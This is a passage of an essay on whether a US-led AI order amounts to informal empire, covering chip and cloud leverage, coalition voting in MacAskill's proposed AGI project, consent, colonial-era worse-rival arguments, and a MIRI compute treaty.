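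Cutting off cloud access works faster than banning chip sales, because the buyer never holds the equipment. The clearest case of such a cutoff against a friendly state involved satellite images rather than AI. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images on an American government platform, and stopped sharing intelligence, while pressing Ukraine to negotiate with Russia. It reversed both decisions about a week later, when Ukraine accepted a proposed ceasefire. Companies can also cut off access. That September Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after reports that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

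Withholding updates does harm more slowly. A model that a country runs in its own data centre would keep working, but it would fall behind, and nobody would repair newly discovered security flaws. Since the best American models are only six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, a buyer whose American model stopped improving might do better with a Chinese one within a year. The best-known precedent involves a company, Huawei. After Washington restricted it in 2019, Google stopped providing its apps for new Huawei phones, and the phones' sales outside China collapsed. Nobody seems to have withheld AI updates from a friendly government yet, though some fear it.

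Chip-location checks rely on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip signs it and sends it back. If the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 300 kilometres away, since light travels about 300 kilometres in one millisecond. A bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 would have required some form of location check on exported AI chips, mainly to catch smugglers. The check itself only gives the supplier information. Buyers fear that the next step is a chip that shuts down when it is in the wrong place or its owner has displeased the US government. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about such features in July 2025, and the company denied that its chips had a kill switch.

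Raising prices is the least dramatic way for a dominant supplier to apply pressure. It could charge an uncooperative country more, or sell cheaply until the country depended on the product and then raise the price. The US government has already put a charge on sales to a rival, though using prices to discipline a coalition member remains hypothetical. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue.

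### Turning to Chinese or open models

Defenders can reply that buyers have alternatives. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. No foreign government can switch off a copy that a Brazilian university has on its own machines, and the university can modify it without waiting for the developer.

This is a good reply for models. Stanciuc reports that cheap Chinese open-weight models have been steadily taking business from American companies. A country that lost access to American models would lose several months of progress, which would matter a lot for cyberdefence but much less for translating government forms. Anthropic points out that businesses have been slower to adopt open Chinese models than closed frontier ones, and that Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models to themselves. If that continues, the free alternative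 will get worse.

The reply is much weaker for chips. Suppose the countries outside a coalition now buy a tenth of Nvidia's output. Anthropic puts Huawei's entire production at 4 per cent of Nvidia's, so it would replace only two-fifths of those purchases and leave nothing for China, which is itself short of chips. Small countries could still run downloaded models on chips they already own, but they could not add much computing capacity.

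Export controls on China also reduce everyone else's choices. In Anthropic's worse scenario, China can export its own chips because American ones, bought legally or smuggled, meet part of its needs at home. Tighter controls, which Anthropic prefers, would end that and so weaken the competitor that buyers would turn to if they wanted to refuse American terms. A defender of the policy can say without contradiction that Chinese competition protects small countries today, but cannot rely on that protection once the policy has succeeded.

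### Separate bargains

Countries might be under a great deal of pressure and still not be part of an empire. The political scientists Daniel Nexon and Thomas Wright suggested in 2007 that the difference is how the weaker countries connect with the centre and with one another. In their ideal type, an empire rules through local intermediaries and makes a separate bargain with each periphery, while the peripheries have few ties among themselves.

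Giving each ruler different terms makes it easier for the centre to divide and rule. A ruler with a grievance will struggle to find allies, and the centre can reward one ruler for helping against another. The East India Company strengthened its position in this way when it made the Nizam of Hyderabad promise to consult it before negotiating with anyone else.

The test must also require that the hub has real control over the spokes, because a wholesaler also makes separate deals with shops that barely know each other. An alliance can have the same shape. In the 1950s the United States signed separate treaties with Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Philippines, partly so that it could stop the South Korean and Taiwanese leaders from starting wars. In Europe, by contrast, it had joined NATO, whose members made promises to one another. The Asian treaties gave the United States more control over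 its allies there than NATO gave it over the Europeans, but it did not govern Japan through them.

Pax Silica's members have some ties to one another, which give it a rim of sorts. On 15 November ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which proposes five working groups on subjects including supply chains and technology security (Bureaucracy Times, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). They agreed to treat protecting supply chains as a shared endeavour (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). Many members also have strong ties that do not pass through Washington. EU countries share a market, a court and a trade policy. Japan and South Korea make things that American chip companies need, so they have something to withhold in return.

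But the valuable benefits come mostly through separate deals. The UAE has its own chip rule, the Philippines is negotiating its own hub, and the State Department plans a cargo-checking system for Panama worth up to $50 million. A common fund might offset this, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of its promised $250 million Congress had approved or anyone had spent. If Washington enforces it, the August letter would also limit members' ties with China but leave them free to deal with one another.

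The Philippines and Panama therefore come close to fitting Nexon and Wright's wheel structure, but Japan and the EU fit it much less well. None of the four is clearly under American control. The Philippines rejected the most intrusive request and is still a member.

Amodei's June plan, as written, looks less imperial. All members would meet common standards, share chips with one another and defend one another, so they would have ties to each other as well as to Washington. Later members would have to accept the terms earlier ones had agreed, but they would know what everyone else had accepted. But the plan does not specify who would negotiate with a candidate. If Washington did so alone, and offered easier terms to a country with useful minerals or a large investment fund, the coalition would soon resemble Pax Silica. The American AI Exports Program already sells to countries one at a time,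 and Anthropic supports such sales as well as a coalition.

### What would settle it

The best evidence would come from a dispute over something other than AI security. If Washington threatened a member's chip supply because of its vote at the United Nations or its tax on American companies, and the member gave way, that would be informal empire. The other members' response would matter too, since they could share their own chips with the threatened country or withhold supplies the United States needs, and an ally with those options would be hard to treat as a subject. If each member instead quietly asked for its own exemption, they would be acting as Nexon and Wright expect the spokes of an empire to act.

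Some evidence may come sooner. In May 2026 Helberg said there were two years to negotiate the terms of New Clark City, so Manila may face the question of American law again before the middle of 2028. Kazakhstan could provide an earlier test. In August it was the only country in both the American and the Chinese coalitions, and it has minerals that both want. If it stays in both and can still buy American chips, the draft letter was mostly rhetoric. If it leaves the Chinese group, it will matter whether it did so because it received a better offer or because it found the consequences of refusing too severe.

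## Whether consent makes a US-led AI order legitimate

No army forced any country to join Pax Silica, and the Philippines stayed in after refusing to accept American law at New Clark City. Defenders of an American-led AI order can therefore say that it rests on consent, unlike British rule in India. If they are right, the order is legitimate, meaning that its members have a good reason, other than fear of the consequences, to respect its decisions. But governments also agree when they are desperate or misinformed, or when refusing would ruin them.

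### Empire by invitation

The best-known case of countries asking for a powerful leader is Western Europe after 1945. Lundestad's *Empire by Invitation?* (1986) argued that American power spread more strikingly than Soviet power in the first years after the war, since the Soviet Union had little influence beyond its border areas. It also argued that if the United States had acquired an empire in Western Europe, the governments there had largely invited it. Britain and France kept control of their domestic policy and much of their foreign policy, so under Michael Doyle's stricter definition of empire, most of what Lundestad described was alliance or hegemony.

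Europe's invitations to the United States began with requests for money. In June 1947 George Marshall, the American secretary of state, offered to help Europe recover if the Europeans drew up a plan. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, took up the offer within days, and 16 governments asked for about $28 billion. The Truman administration cut this to $17 billion, and Congress eventually provided about $13 billion.

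European governments also wanted American soldiers. The United States had brought home most of the three million troops it had in Europe when Germany surrendered. In March 1948 Britain, France and the Low Countries signed a defence treaty, and Bevin pressed Washington for an Atlantic one, partly because Norway feared that Moscow would demand a pact. The North Atlantic Treaty followed in April 1949. After North Korea attacked the South in 1950, the Europeans asked for more American troops and an American supreme commander. The United States sent four more divisions, and General Eisenhower took command.

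The Americans had their own reasons to agree, including export markets and fear of communism. But European governments repeatedly wanted a larger American commitment than Washington first intended, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the United States forced itself on them.

### Why Europeans accepted an American leader

A strong protector may dominate the weak country that invites it in, or leave when that country needs it most, as the United States did after the First World War. Ikenberry's *Power and liberal order* (2005) describes two bargains that dealt with these risks. In one, the United States gave Europeans and East Asians protection and access to its markets and technology, and they gave it diplomatic, economic and logistical support. In the other, they accepted American leadership, and the United States agreed to follow common rules and consult them on decisions.

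Ikenberry, an American political scientist, gives three reasons why other countries could believe the United States would keep its half of the second bargain. American policy was fairly predictable, because it was made through an open political process under the rule of law. Foreign governments could influence that process, for example by lobbying Congress, which he calls "voice opportunities". And because of institutions such as NATO and the world trade system, any member, including the strongest, stood to lose something if it broke its word. The United States gained from this restraint, since willing partners need less coercion and its influence might continue after it lost its lead in power.

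A dispute over steel tariffs shows how a binding institution can work. In 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs on imported steel. The European Union and others won a case against them at the World Trade Organization in November 2003, the EU prepared tariffs on American goods, and Bush withdrew the steel tariffs the next month. But the EU could use its large market to retaliate, and a ruling for a small country might have achieved much less. The organization also bound the United States only as long as the United States allowed it to, since its appeal court has been unable to hear any case since December 2019 because successive American administrations have blocked the appointment of judges.

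The end of the Cold War was a harder test of the theory. Neorealists, who think states form alliances mainly against threats, expected American alliances to weaken after the Soviet Union collapsed. Ikenberry replied in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* that they underrated how strongly institutions bind states. NATO survived, and Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined in 1999, but their fear of Russia could explain their joining almost as well as their trust in institutions.

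Ikenberry goes too far when he concludes that these features made an American empire "a structural impossibility". His first reason for trusting the United States was the quality of its domestic political institutions, and V-Dem has since downgraded the country. If he is right about why the old order was acceptable, allies now have less reason to accept a new one on the same terms.

### Who did the inviting, and how freely

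An invitation carries only as much authority as its sender has. When Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia in August 1968, Moscow said that Czechoslovak leaders had asked for help. It had a secret letter from five hardliners, but the government opposed the invasion.

Western Europe's invitations came from elected governments, which is far better, but the United States had helped some of those governments win. Before the Italian election of April 1948, the CIA secretly funded parties opposed to the Communists, and Marshall warned that Italy would get no aid if the Communists took power. The Christian Democrats won 48 per cent of the vote and the Communist-led alliance 31. Secret money probably doesn't explain so wide a gap, but Italians still voted under the threat of losing aid. Some people covered by the invitations had almost no say in the governments that issued them, such as the Muslim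 majority in French Algeria, which the North Atlantic Treaty protected.

The choice was not entirely free either. In 1946 Britain accepted an American loan on condition that it would soon let holders of sterling exchange their pounds for dollars. British ministers knew the condition was dangerous, but they agreed to it because the country was so short of dollars. Britain began the exchange in July 1947, and its reserves fell so fast that it had to stop after about five weeks.

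European governments could refuse America's military leadership without losing its other support. Sweden and Ireland took Marshall aid and stayed out of NATO. Sweden joined only in 2024, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 1966 Charles de Gaulle pulled France out of NATO's joint command and told American troops to leave, and they were gone by the following spring. By contrast, when Hungary's government announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Soviet alliance, the Soviet army attacked three days later. De Gaulle's success is the most persuasive evidence that America's European allies were not its subjects, because it shows that an ally could withdraw its consent after giving it.

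The United States behaved very differently in Latin America, even though it had joined binding institutions there too. The charter of the Organization of American States, signed in 1948, gave each member one vote and forbade any state to intervene in another's affairs for any reason. The United States still helped overthrow Guatemala's government in 1954. In April 1965 President Johnson sent troops to the Dominican Republic without consulting the organization, and its members approved an inter-American force only after the Americans had landed.

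East Asia fell somewhere in between. Ikenberry himself sees America's separate security ties there as "a glimmering" of a neo-imperial order built on client states and special relationships.

Dobson and Marsh point out that the United States could not topple inconvenient leaders or build client states in Western Europe, because it was dealing with long-established countries that were also its key allies. Washington needed their factories, ports and armies against the Soviet Union, but it needed very little from Guatemala. The institutions worked best where the weaker members had something to withhold. In AI, the Netherlands, with its lithography machines, is in roughly the position of postwar France, while most African countries are closer to the position of Guatemala.

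### When agreement counts

In 1748 David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government merely by staying in the country. He compared it to saying that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by staying on board, though he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Consent needs a real alternative, which for a country means a tolerable future outside the arrangement. A proposal can pass Nozick's test for an offer even when the country receiving it has no such future because its position was already hopeless.

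Consent also requires information. A patient who signs a form without hearing the risks has not consented to them. Members of an AI coalition would be relying on promises about systems that only a few engineers understand, so they would need to test those systems themselves or have someone they trust do it.

Even informed consent at the start cannot cover decisions that nobody foresaw, such as NATO's bombing of Serbia. A long-lasting arrangement therefore has to give its members a share in later decisions. NATO does this by acting only when no ally objects. It also lets any member leave on a year's notice, so a member's choice to stay is some evidence that it still consents.

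These conditions are matters of degree, and a strong right to leave can make up for a weak vote. Shoppers do not need a say in how a supermarket is run if they can easily go to another. But if one project is the only source of the most powerful AI, members can leave only by giving up that AI, so they have to rely on their votes.

### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) is the most detailed design for such a project, and includes his reasons and a draft treaty. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than the people who do it now. Member democracies would build it together and ban all other frontier training, so the project would have a monopoly for at least a short time. It could then slow down at dangerous moments without being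 overtaken.

*My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill, 2026) proposes nine founding countries. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. The proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. China and Taiwan could both buy shares, Taiwan under the name "Chinese Taipei".

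MacAskill's model is Intelsat, an international organization founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members voted in proportion to their investment, and the United States began with 61 per cent of the votes. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped each member's share at 40 per cent. MacAskill's treaty would likewise be provisional, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner.

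Intelsat is an encouraging precedent, but other countries' stakes in it grew as they used more of its satellites, so they were stronger when they renegotiated. If AGI is as powerful as MacAskill expects, the delay before permanent talks might instead make the country with the most control over it much stronger.

### Counting the votes

Under the plan, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, an average of just under 2 per cent each. Another 10 per cent is for countries "in good standing", which mainly means they have not trained frontier models without permission. Countries, companies and individuals outside the founding group could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

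If every share carried a vote, the United States could decide ordinary matters alone with its 52 per cent. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes (66.7 per cent) and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The other shareholders have at most 48 per cent, so they could never pass a major decision against the United States. To pass one itself, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points and the support of five other founders. Even the votes of all eight other founders would bring it only to 67 per cent, which is barely enough, and any four of them could stop it by refusing. On these figures, the United States can block major decisions but cannot impose them.

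Shares held by companies and individuals, however, earn profits but carry no votes. The draft treaty does not explicitly say whether the 10 per cent for countries in good standing would carry votes, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so countries outside the project presumably could not vote their shares. The draft also omits the rule about two-thirds of the founders, which appears only in the summary of the plan, so two-thirds of the votes would be enough.

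The table shows the American share of the votes under that draft, assuming that only voting shares count towards the total.

| Who holds the 23 per cent for sale | Do the 10 per cent for countries in good standing vote? | Voting shares, out of 100 | American share of votes | Could the US pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet, or only companies | No | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |
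| Nobody yet, or only companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5% | Yes, just |
| Only countries | No | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| Only countries | Yes | 100 | 52% | No |

Since the shares go on sale in stages, the project would begin in the situation shown in one of the table's first two rows. The United States could then choose the company that builds AGI, decide when to deploy it and rule on which countries are in good standing. It could also amend the treaty, because amendments are major decisions too. If non-members' shares carry no votes, it would keep this power until other countries had bought more than 11 of the 23 points.

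MacAskill does not intend this, since he wants "meaningful constraints on US power" over the most important decisions. Adding one sentence to the treaty to restore the founders' rule would fix the problem. But the other founders would have to insist on it before signing, because they might not have the votes to add it afterwards.

Some momentous choices, such as the size and timing of training runs, are not on the list of major decisions and so would count as ordinary. However, a two-thirds vote would set the safety policy that training runs have to follow.

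This also weakens one of his arguments for a coalition. He thinks few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want it than a leader picked at random. If each of the nine leaders had an independent 10 per cent chance of wanting to be a dictator, the chance that at least five of them did would be less than one in a thousand. But this makes the coalition safer only when the median leader decides, and on ordinary matters the American president would decide. The leaders' ambitions might also not be independent, since authoritarian politics can spread from one democracy to another.

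### Split weights and kill switches

In addition to votes, MacAskill wants the project to encrypt its models' weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody can unlock them unless two-thirds agree. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model.

One method he suggests is Shamir's secret sharing, a 1979 technique that divides a secret among people by giving each of them a point on a curve. In the simplest version, the curve is a straight line and the secret is the height at which it crosses the vertical axis. One point doesn't reveal the secret, because countless lines pass through it, but any two points determine the line. More complicated curves need more points. The nine founders could each hold one point on a curve that takes six points to determine, so that any six could recover the key but five would learn nothing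 about it.

Because the six would not have to include the United States, the other founders could unlock the weights without American consent and run the model on the half of the project's computing power that is outside the United States. This gives them much more power than their 15 per cent of the shares does, so it is a real check, and Washington would probably resist it.

The protection is weaker once the model is in use, because the data centres have to decrypt the weights to run it. A government that seized a data centre while the model was running might be able to copy them. MacAskill proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in case the United States takes over the data centres after creating AGI. He does not say whether one leader could act alone. If one could, New Zealand could shut down the whole project, but if several had to agree, the Americans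 might have time to disconnect the switches.

He admits that the United States might not accept this. A milder version, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, would give each founder its own portion of the chips and the ability to destroy them if others broke the agreement. That version would be easier to accept because it is weaker. The Americans could keep running everything on their own chips.

### Who would be consenting

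The Netherlands and Japan could give fairly meaningful consent to this plan. They have chip-making equipment to bargain with, and MacAskill recommends that other democracies form a group before they approach Washington. But they could lose their bargaining power by joining. One benefit to the United States that MacAskill lists is a possible guarantee that the most advanced chips would go only to the project.

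The conditions are much harder to meet for everyone else. A country outside the project could stay in good standing by giving up frontier training. In return, it would get access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Ghana would lose little, because it has no prospect of training frontier models. But a country that refused would lose all AI-related trade, which would be most trade if AI does essentially all economically useful work. Refusing might then be about as attractive as jumping into the sea in Hume's example.

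These countries would also have little information or influence. Their listed benefits don't include a right to inspect the models, and only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the board. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project cost that much, a seat would require more than $10 billion, around a tenth of Ghana's annual economic output. The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause, even for members. A country that left could presumably remain in good standing by not training its own models, but it would lose its right to buy frontier chips.

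MacAskill acknowledges that the small group of founders, nine countries with about 9 per cent of the world's people, is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". But he argues that this may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control over AGI, because the United States would not accept less influence and the likely alternative is that one country makes all the decisions. He holds the proposal tentatively and has become more hesitant about it since he first wrote it.

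This reply is convincing as advice to Germany or Canada. Having some say over AGI is better than having none, and a government may reasonably sign an unfair agreement to avoid a worse one.

If a fairer vote is infeasible only because the United States would refuse it, the United States cannot cite that infeasibility to show that the outcome is fair. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that this child will not be unless the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. Each step may be true, but the kidnapper cannot use the argument to justify his demand, because he is the one making the second step true. Unlike a kidnapper, the United States has a fair claim to a large share of what its companies build, but it would also be citing an obstacle it created. The infeasibility of a fairer vote gives other countries a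 reason to join, but it does not give those that stay out a duty to obey.

### What other publics and governments want

Most people around the world do not trust the United States to manage AI, so its large share of the votes matters more. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that a median of 53 per cent of adults across 25 countries trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that 55 per cent trusted their own governments to do so.

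At least six in ten adults in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States on AI, the highest shares in the survey. None of these countries is a founder in MacAskill's plan, while adults in most of the European countries surveyed broadly distrusted the United States. Kenyans, Nigerians and Indonesians also tended to trust China and the EU, so their answers do not mean they would side with the United States.

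The next year's Pew survey, which covered 37 countries, looks better for China (Lippert, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, 2026). In seven middle-income countries, a median of 43 per cent trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35 per cent for the United States and 34 per cent for the EU (The News International, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*, 2026). China came first in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, among other places. Chinese state television presents this as a Chinese lead across 12 countries and regions (CGTN, *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI*, 2026).

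The two surveys covered different countries, so they don't show that trust in China rose from 27 to 43 per cent. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports a poll by the firm Public First of 18,000 people in 15 countries, which found that most thought China was ahead in AI but trusted it less.

General opinion has moved against Washington, though. Miner (2026), in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S*, found that people in most countries Pew surveyed viewed China more positively than the US, and in all 25 countries of the 2025 study people who liked China were more likely to trust it on AI. But Ruberry (2026), in *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership*, reports that trust in both countries as leaders has been falling. None of these polls asked about a coalition, and people can trust a country to regulate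 AI without agreeing to obey its rules.

Governments have been clearer about wanting a say. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for governance that gave everyone access to AI, especially people in poorer countries. That July, at the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro, President Lula of Brazil warned against letting AI become a privilege of a few countries, and the members asked for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance. In its 2024 AI strategy, the African Union calls for African countries to build their own capacity and take part in writing global rules.

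The United States has taken the opposite position. In September 2025 it told the United Nations that it rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the General Assembly voted to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with 117 countries in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against.

Many of those 117 governments are autocracies, so the vote does not measure what their people want. The vote also committed them to little, since the panel can only give advice. India signed the Pax Silica declaration, which concerns chips, in the same month as the vote, and the UAE belongs to both Pax Silica and the BRICS group. These governments apparently want both American technology and a say in the rules, and see no need to choose between them.

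### Evidence from refusals

Norwegians voted against joining the European Community in 1972 and the European Union in 1994. Norway still sells to the EU's single market, although it must adopt many EU rules without voting on them, and it remains one of the richest countries in the world. Because Norway could refuse membership and still prosper, outsiders can be fairly confident that Sweden consented freely when it voted to join in 1994.

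An AI coalition could pass the same kind of test. If countries with good alternatives, such as large energy exporters or makers of chip equipment, joined about as readily as countries without them, the terms would probably be attractive in themselves. If nearly all the recruits were countries that would lose their chips by staying out, their joining would mostly reflect their need for chips.

The order of negotiations will also matter. In September 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised to work on AI safety with Canada, Britain and other allies, The News International reports. If those governments first agreed on terms among themselves, as MacAskill advises, they could demand that the treaty include the founders' rule. The United States would then have to accept or refuse a written limit on its power. If it accepted, the decisive test would be the first time four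 founders voted against deploying a model that the American president wanted to use.

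## Whether a worse rival justifies taking the lead

Even if other countries never agreed to American leadership in AI, its advocates would have an argument left. They think that China will take the lead if the United States does not, and that most people would then be worse off. Lugard said much the same about Germany in Africa, and Wellesley's worry about France helped to bring Company troops to Hyderabad. The worse-power argument has four steps:

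1. Some power is going to dominate.
2. The rival would be worse than we would.
3. If we take the lead, the rival cannot.
4. So we should take the lead.

The argument that a worse rival justifies taking the lead also depends on the premise that competing for the lead will not itself cause something as bad as the rival's rule. Two rivals can also use the argument against each other at the same time. In 1880 the Berlin banker Adolph von Hansemann urged the German government to take north-eastern New Guinea, partly to stop Britain from getting all of the island that the Dutch had not claimed. Three years later the British colony of Queensland tried to annex the same territory to keep Germany out.

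### Queensland and New Guinea

Queensland lies just across the Torres Strait from New Guinea. Its agent in London gave the colonial secretary, Lord Derby, three reasons for annexing New Guinea, and Derby repeated them to the House of Lords (UK Parliament, *HL Deb 20 April 1883 vol 278 cc724-31*). A foreign power might threaten shipping in the strait or open a prison colony on the island, and Australian adventurers might settle there, beyond the reach of British law.

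The evidence of a German threat was thin. In November 1882 a German newspaper recommended annexing New Guinea, and the Sydney Morning Herald reprinted the article. On 18 March 1883 a German warship, the Carola, left Sydney. Overlack's *Queensland's Annexation of Papua* reports that two days later Queensland's premier, Sir Thomas McIlwraith, ordered a magistrate to take possession of eastern New Guinea. The magistrate raised the flag at Port Moresby on 4 April, in front of 13 Europeans and about 200 Papuans. When Derby asked for specific information, Queensland cited general rumours about Germany and Italy, and a rumour that the Carola had sailed to annex territory. London cancelled the annexation in July.

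German records show that Queensland was partly right. Hansemann had written his plan at Bismarck's request, as Van Dijk explains in *Germany Enters the Colonial Race* (2015). But the German parliament had recently voted, by 128 to 112, against subsidising a trading company in Samoa, and in February 1881 Bismarck offered Hansemann only naval and consular protection. Hansemann and another banker carried on in secret and founded a New Guinea consortium in 1882. So some powerful Germans wanted the territory, but in April 1883 their government was not planning to take it. The Germans who wanted it were interested in the north coast, while Queensland was mainly worried about the south.

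People who dismissed the threat were also soon proved wrong. A July 1883 article, reproduced in the Dutch Australian Cultural Centre's *Annexation of New Guinea 1883* (2026), called the fear of Germany "utterly groundless". According to Van Dijk's *The New Guinea Protectorates*, the bankers shelved their preparations because of Queensland's annexation, but they resumed them by June 1884 and Bismarck gave his approval in August. The Germans declared their first protectorate in the region on 3 November, sixteen months after the article, and a British squadron held its own ceremony at Port Moresby three days later. Overlack puts the German protectorate a month after the British one, but Van Dijk gives the date and place of each ceremony.

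Queensland may have helped to bring about what it feared. Overlack describes a "vicious circle" in which Australian demands for annexation worried German traders, who then asked Berlin for protection. The traders had other grievances too. In the month of the annexation, the captain of a Queensland-licensed ship recruiting plantation workers set fire to a German trading station's copra, and the whole station burned down. Queensland gave Bismarck a pretext and some eager petitioners, but it did not make Germany a colonial power. He also claimed Togo, Cameroon and South West Africa in 1884, for reasons that had much more to do with German politics and European diplomacy.

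Some Australians drew the opposite lesson. The war historian S. S. Mackenzie, in an extract published as Habele Institute's *German Colonization in the Pacific*, called Queensland's annexation "prescient" and blamed London for disowning it. His view has some merit, because when Bismarck approved the bankers' expedition, he promised to protect only places that no other power had claimed. Germany might have stayed out if London had confirmed the annexation in 1883. Instead, Queensland alarmed the Germans without creating a lasting obstacle to them.

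Even if the annexation had succeeded, it is doubtful that the Papuans would have gained from it. One of Queensland's first acts after the annexation was to send a labour-recruiting ship to New Guinea. Many people in Britain suspected that Queensland wanted workers for its sugar plantations, though McIlwraith denied it. Queensland had considered how a German New Guinea would affect its own security, but nobody had asked the Papuans which government they would prefer.

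### Lugard's case for holding Uganda

In 1892 the Imperial British East Africa Company, which then held Uganda, was running out of money and planned to leave. Lugard campaigned for Britain to stay. In a letter to The Times that October, summarised in the Auckland Star's *Affairs in Uganda*, he argued that withdrawal would increase slavery and anarchy and lead to a massacre of African Protestants, whereas staying would be neither difficult nor expensive. He also thought that occupying Uganda would strengthen Britain's claim to the Nile valley against France and the Belgians in the Congo. British chambers of commerce made the commercial case for staying. Lugard reported the next year in *The Rise of Our East African Empire* that they wanted new markets because other countries were raising tariffs.

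Germany was no longer the rival in Uganda, which it had recognised as part of the British sphere in 1890. The danger to the Protestants was more immediate, but Lugard had made it worse by helping them to defeat the Catholics earlier in 1892. Britain may well have owed the Protestants protection after taking their side. This is a general problem with the worse-power argument, because each intervention can create new dangers that then count as reasons to stay.

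Britain declared a protectorate over Uganda in 1894, but the rivalry with France continued. A French expedition reached Fashoda, on the upper Nile, in July 1898, and the two countries came close to war before it withdrew. The main French grievance was Britain's occupation of Egypt, so holding Uganda probably did not provoke the expedition, but it did little to stop it either. Britain had tried to get a column from Uganda to the upper Nile first, but the column's Sudanese soldiers mutinied in 1897, and the army that confronted the French came from Egypt.

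### Whether anyone has to dominate

Bismarck's change of policy supports one part of the case for an American lead. A rival's present intentions are poor evidence of what it will do in a few years, so a government that waits for proof may wait too long. Aschenbrenner admits in Situational Awareness that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, and that it might behave responsibly with superintelligence. He relies more on incentives. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, either side could win by secretly breaking a treaty, and each would fear that the other was about to do so.

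He contrasts this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could win by secretly building more. A treaty to stop short of superintelligence would be more like one that abolished nuclear weapons, because a little cheating could make one side much stronger than the other.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction, has tried to design a treaty that could work despite this problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor runs above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1,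 released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would limit new runs to less than developers had already used. People could keep using existing models.

Governments would find AI chips by tracing sales, monitoring electricity use, inspecting sites and listening to whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in training, so 16 of them would need about two years to complete a training run of the banned size. To complete a run a thousand times larger within a year, a cheater would have to hide about 32,000 chips and their power supply.

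This partly answers Aschenbrenner, who assumes that the cheater starts only months from a decisive advantage. An early treaty would stop everyone much further away. A treaty would work less well for research, because better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same number of operations, and a few people with a good idea are much harder to find than a data centre. MIRI would ban the relevant research, but Scher and colleagues accept that technical progress could weaken the agreement, that it would end the American lead, and that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

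Colonial rivals sometimes agreed to leave a place alone. In 1878 Britain and France promised each other to respect the independence of the New Hebrides, a group of Pacific islands, and neither annexed them. But the promise was easy to check because annexation is public, and in 1906 the two countries took control of the islands together.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, also wants an international agreement. Its July 2026 proposal would delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group's researchers recommend that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. They say American companies should resume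 only if Beijing seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they can without losing.

A government can fairly say that a race is inevitable only after a rival has rejected a serious offer to avoid one. No American government appears to have made China such an offer.

### How much worse China would be

The advocates have strong evidence of Chinese repression. Aschenbrenner writes that China has detained a million Uyghurs, crushed Hong Kong's freedoms, and used phone tracking, DNA databases and facial recognition to control its population. He adds that police have summoned parents because their child went to a protest while studying abroad.

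Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, also shows how software can direct mass detention. The police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, phones and home visits. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that officers used with it, and found that it flagged people as suspicious if they used too much electricity or avoided the front door. According to a leaked official bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to camps they called education and training centres, and arrested another 706. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's treatment of the Uyghurs and other Muslims there might amount to crimes against humanity.

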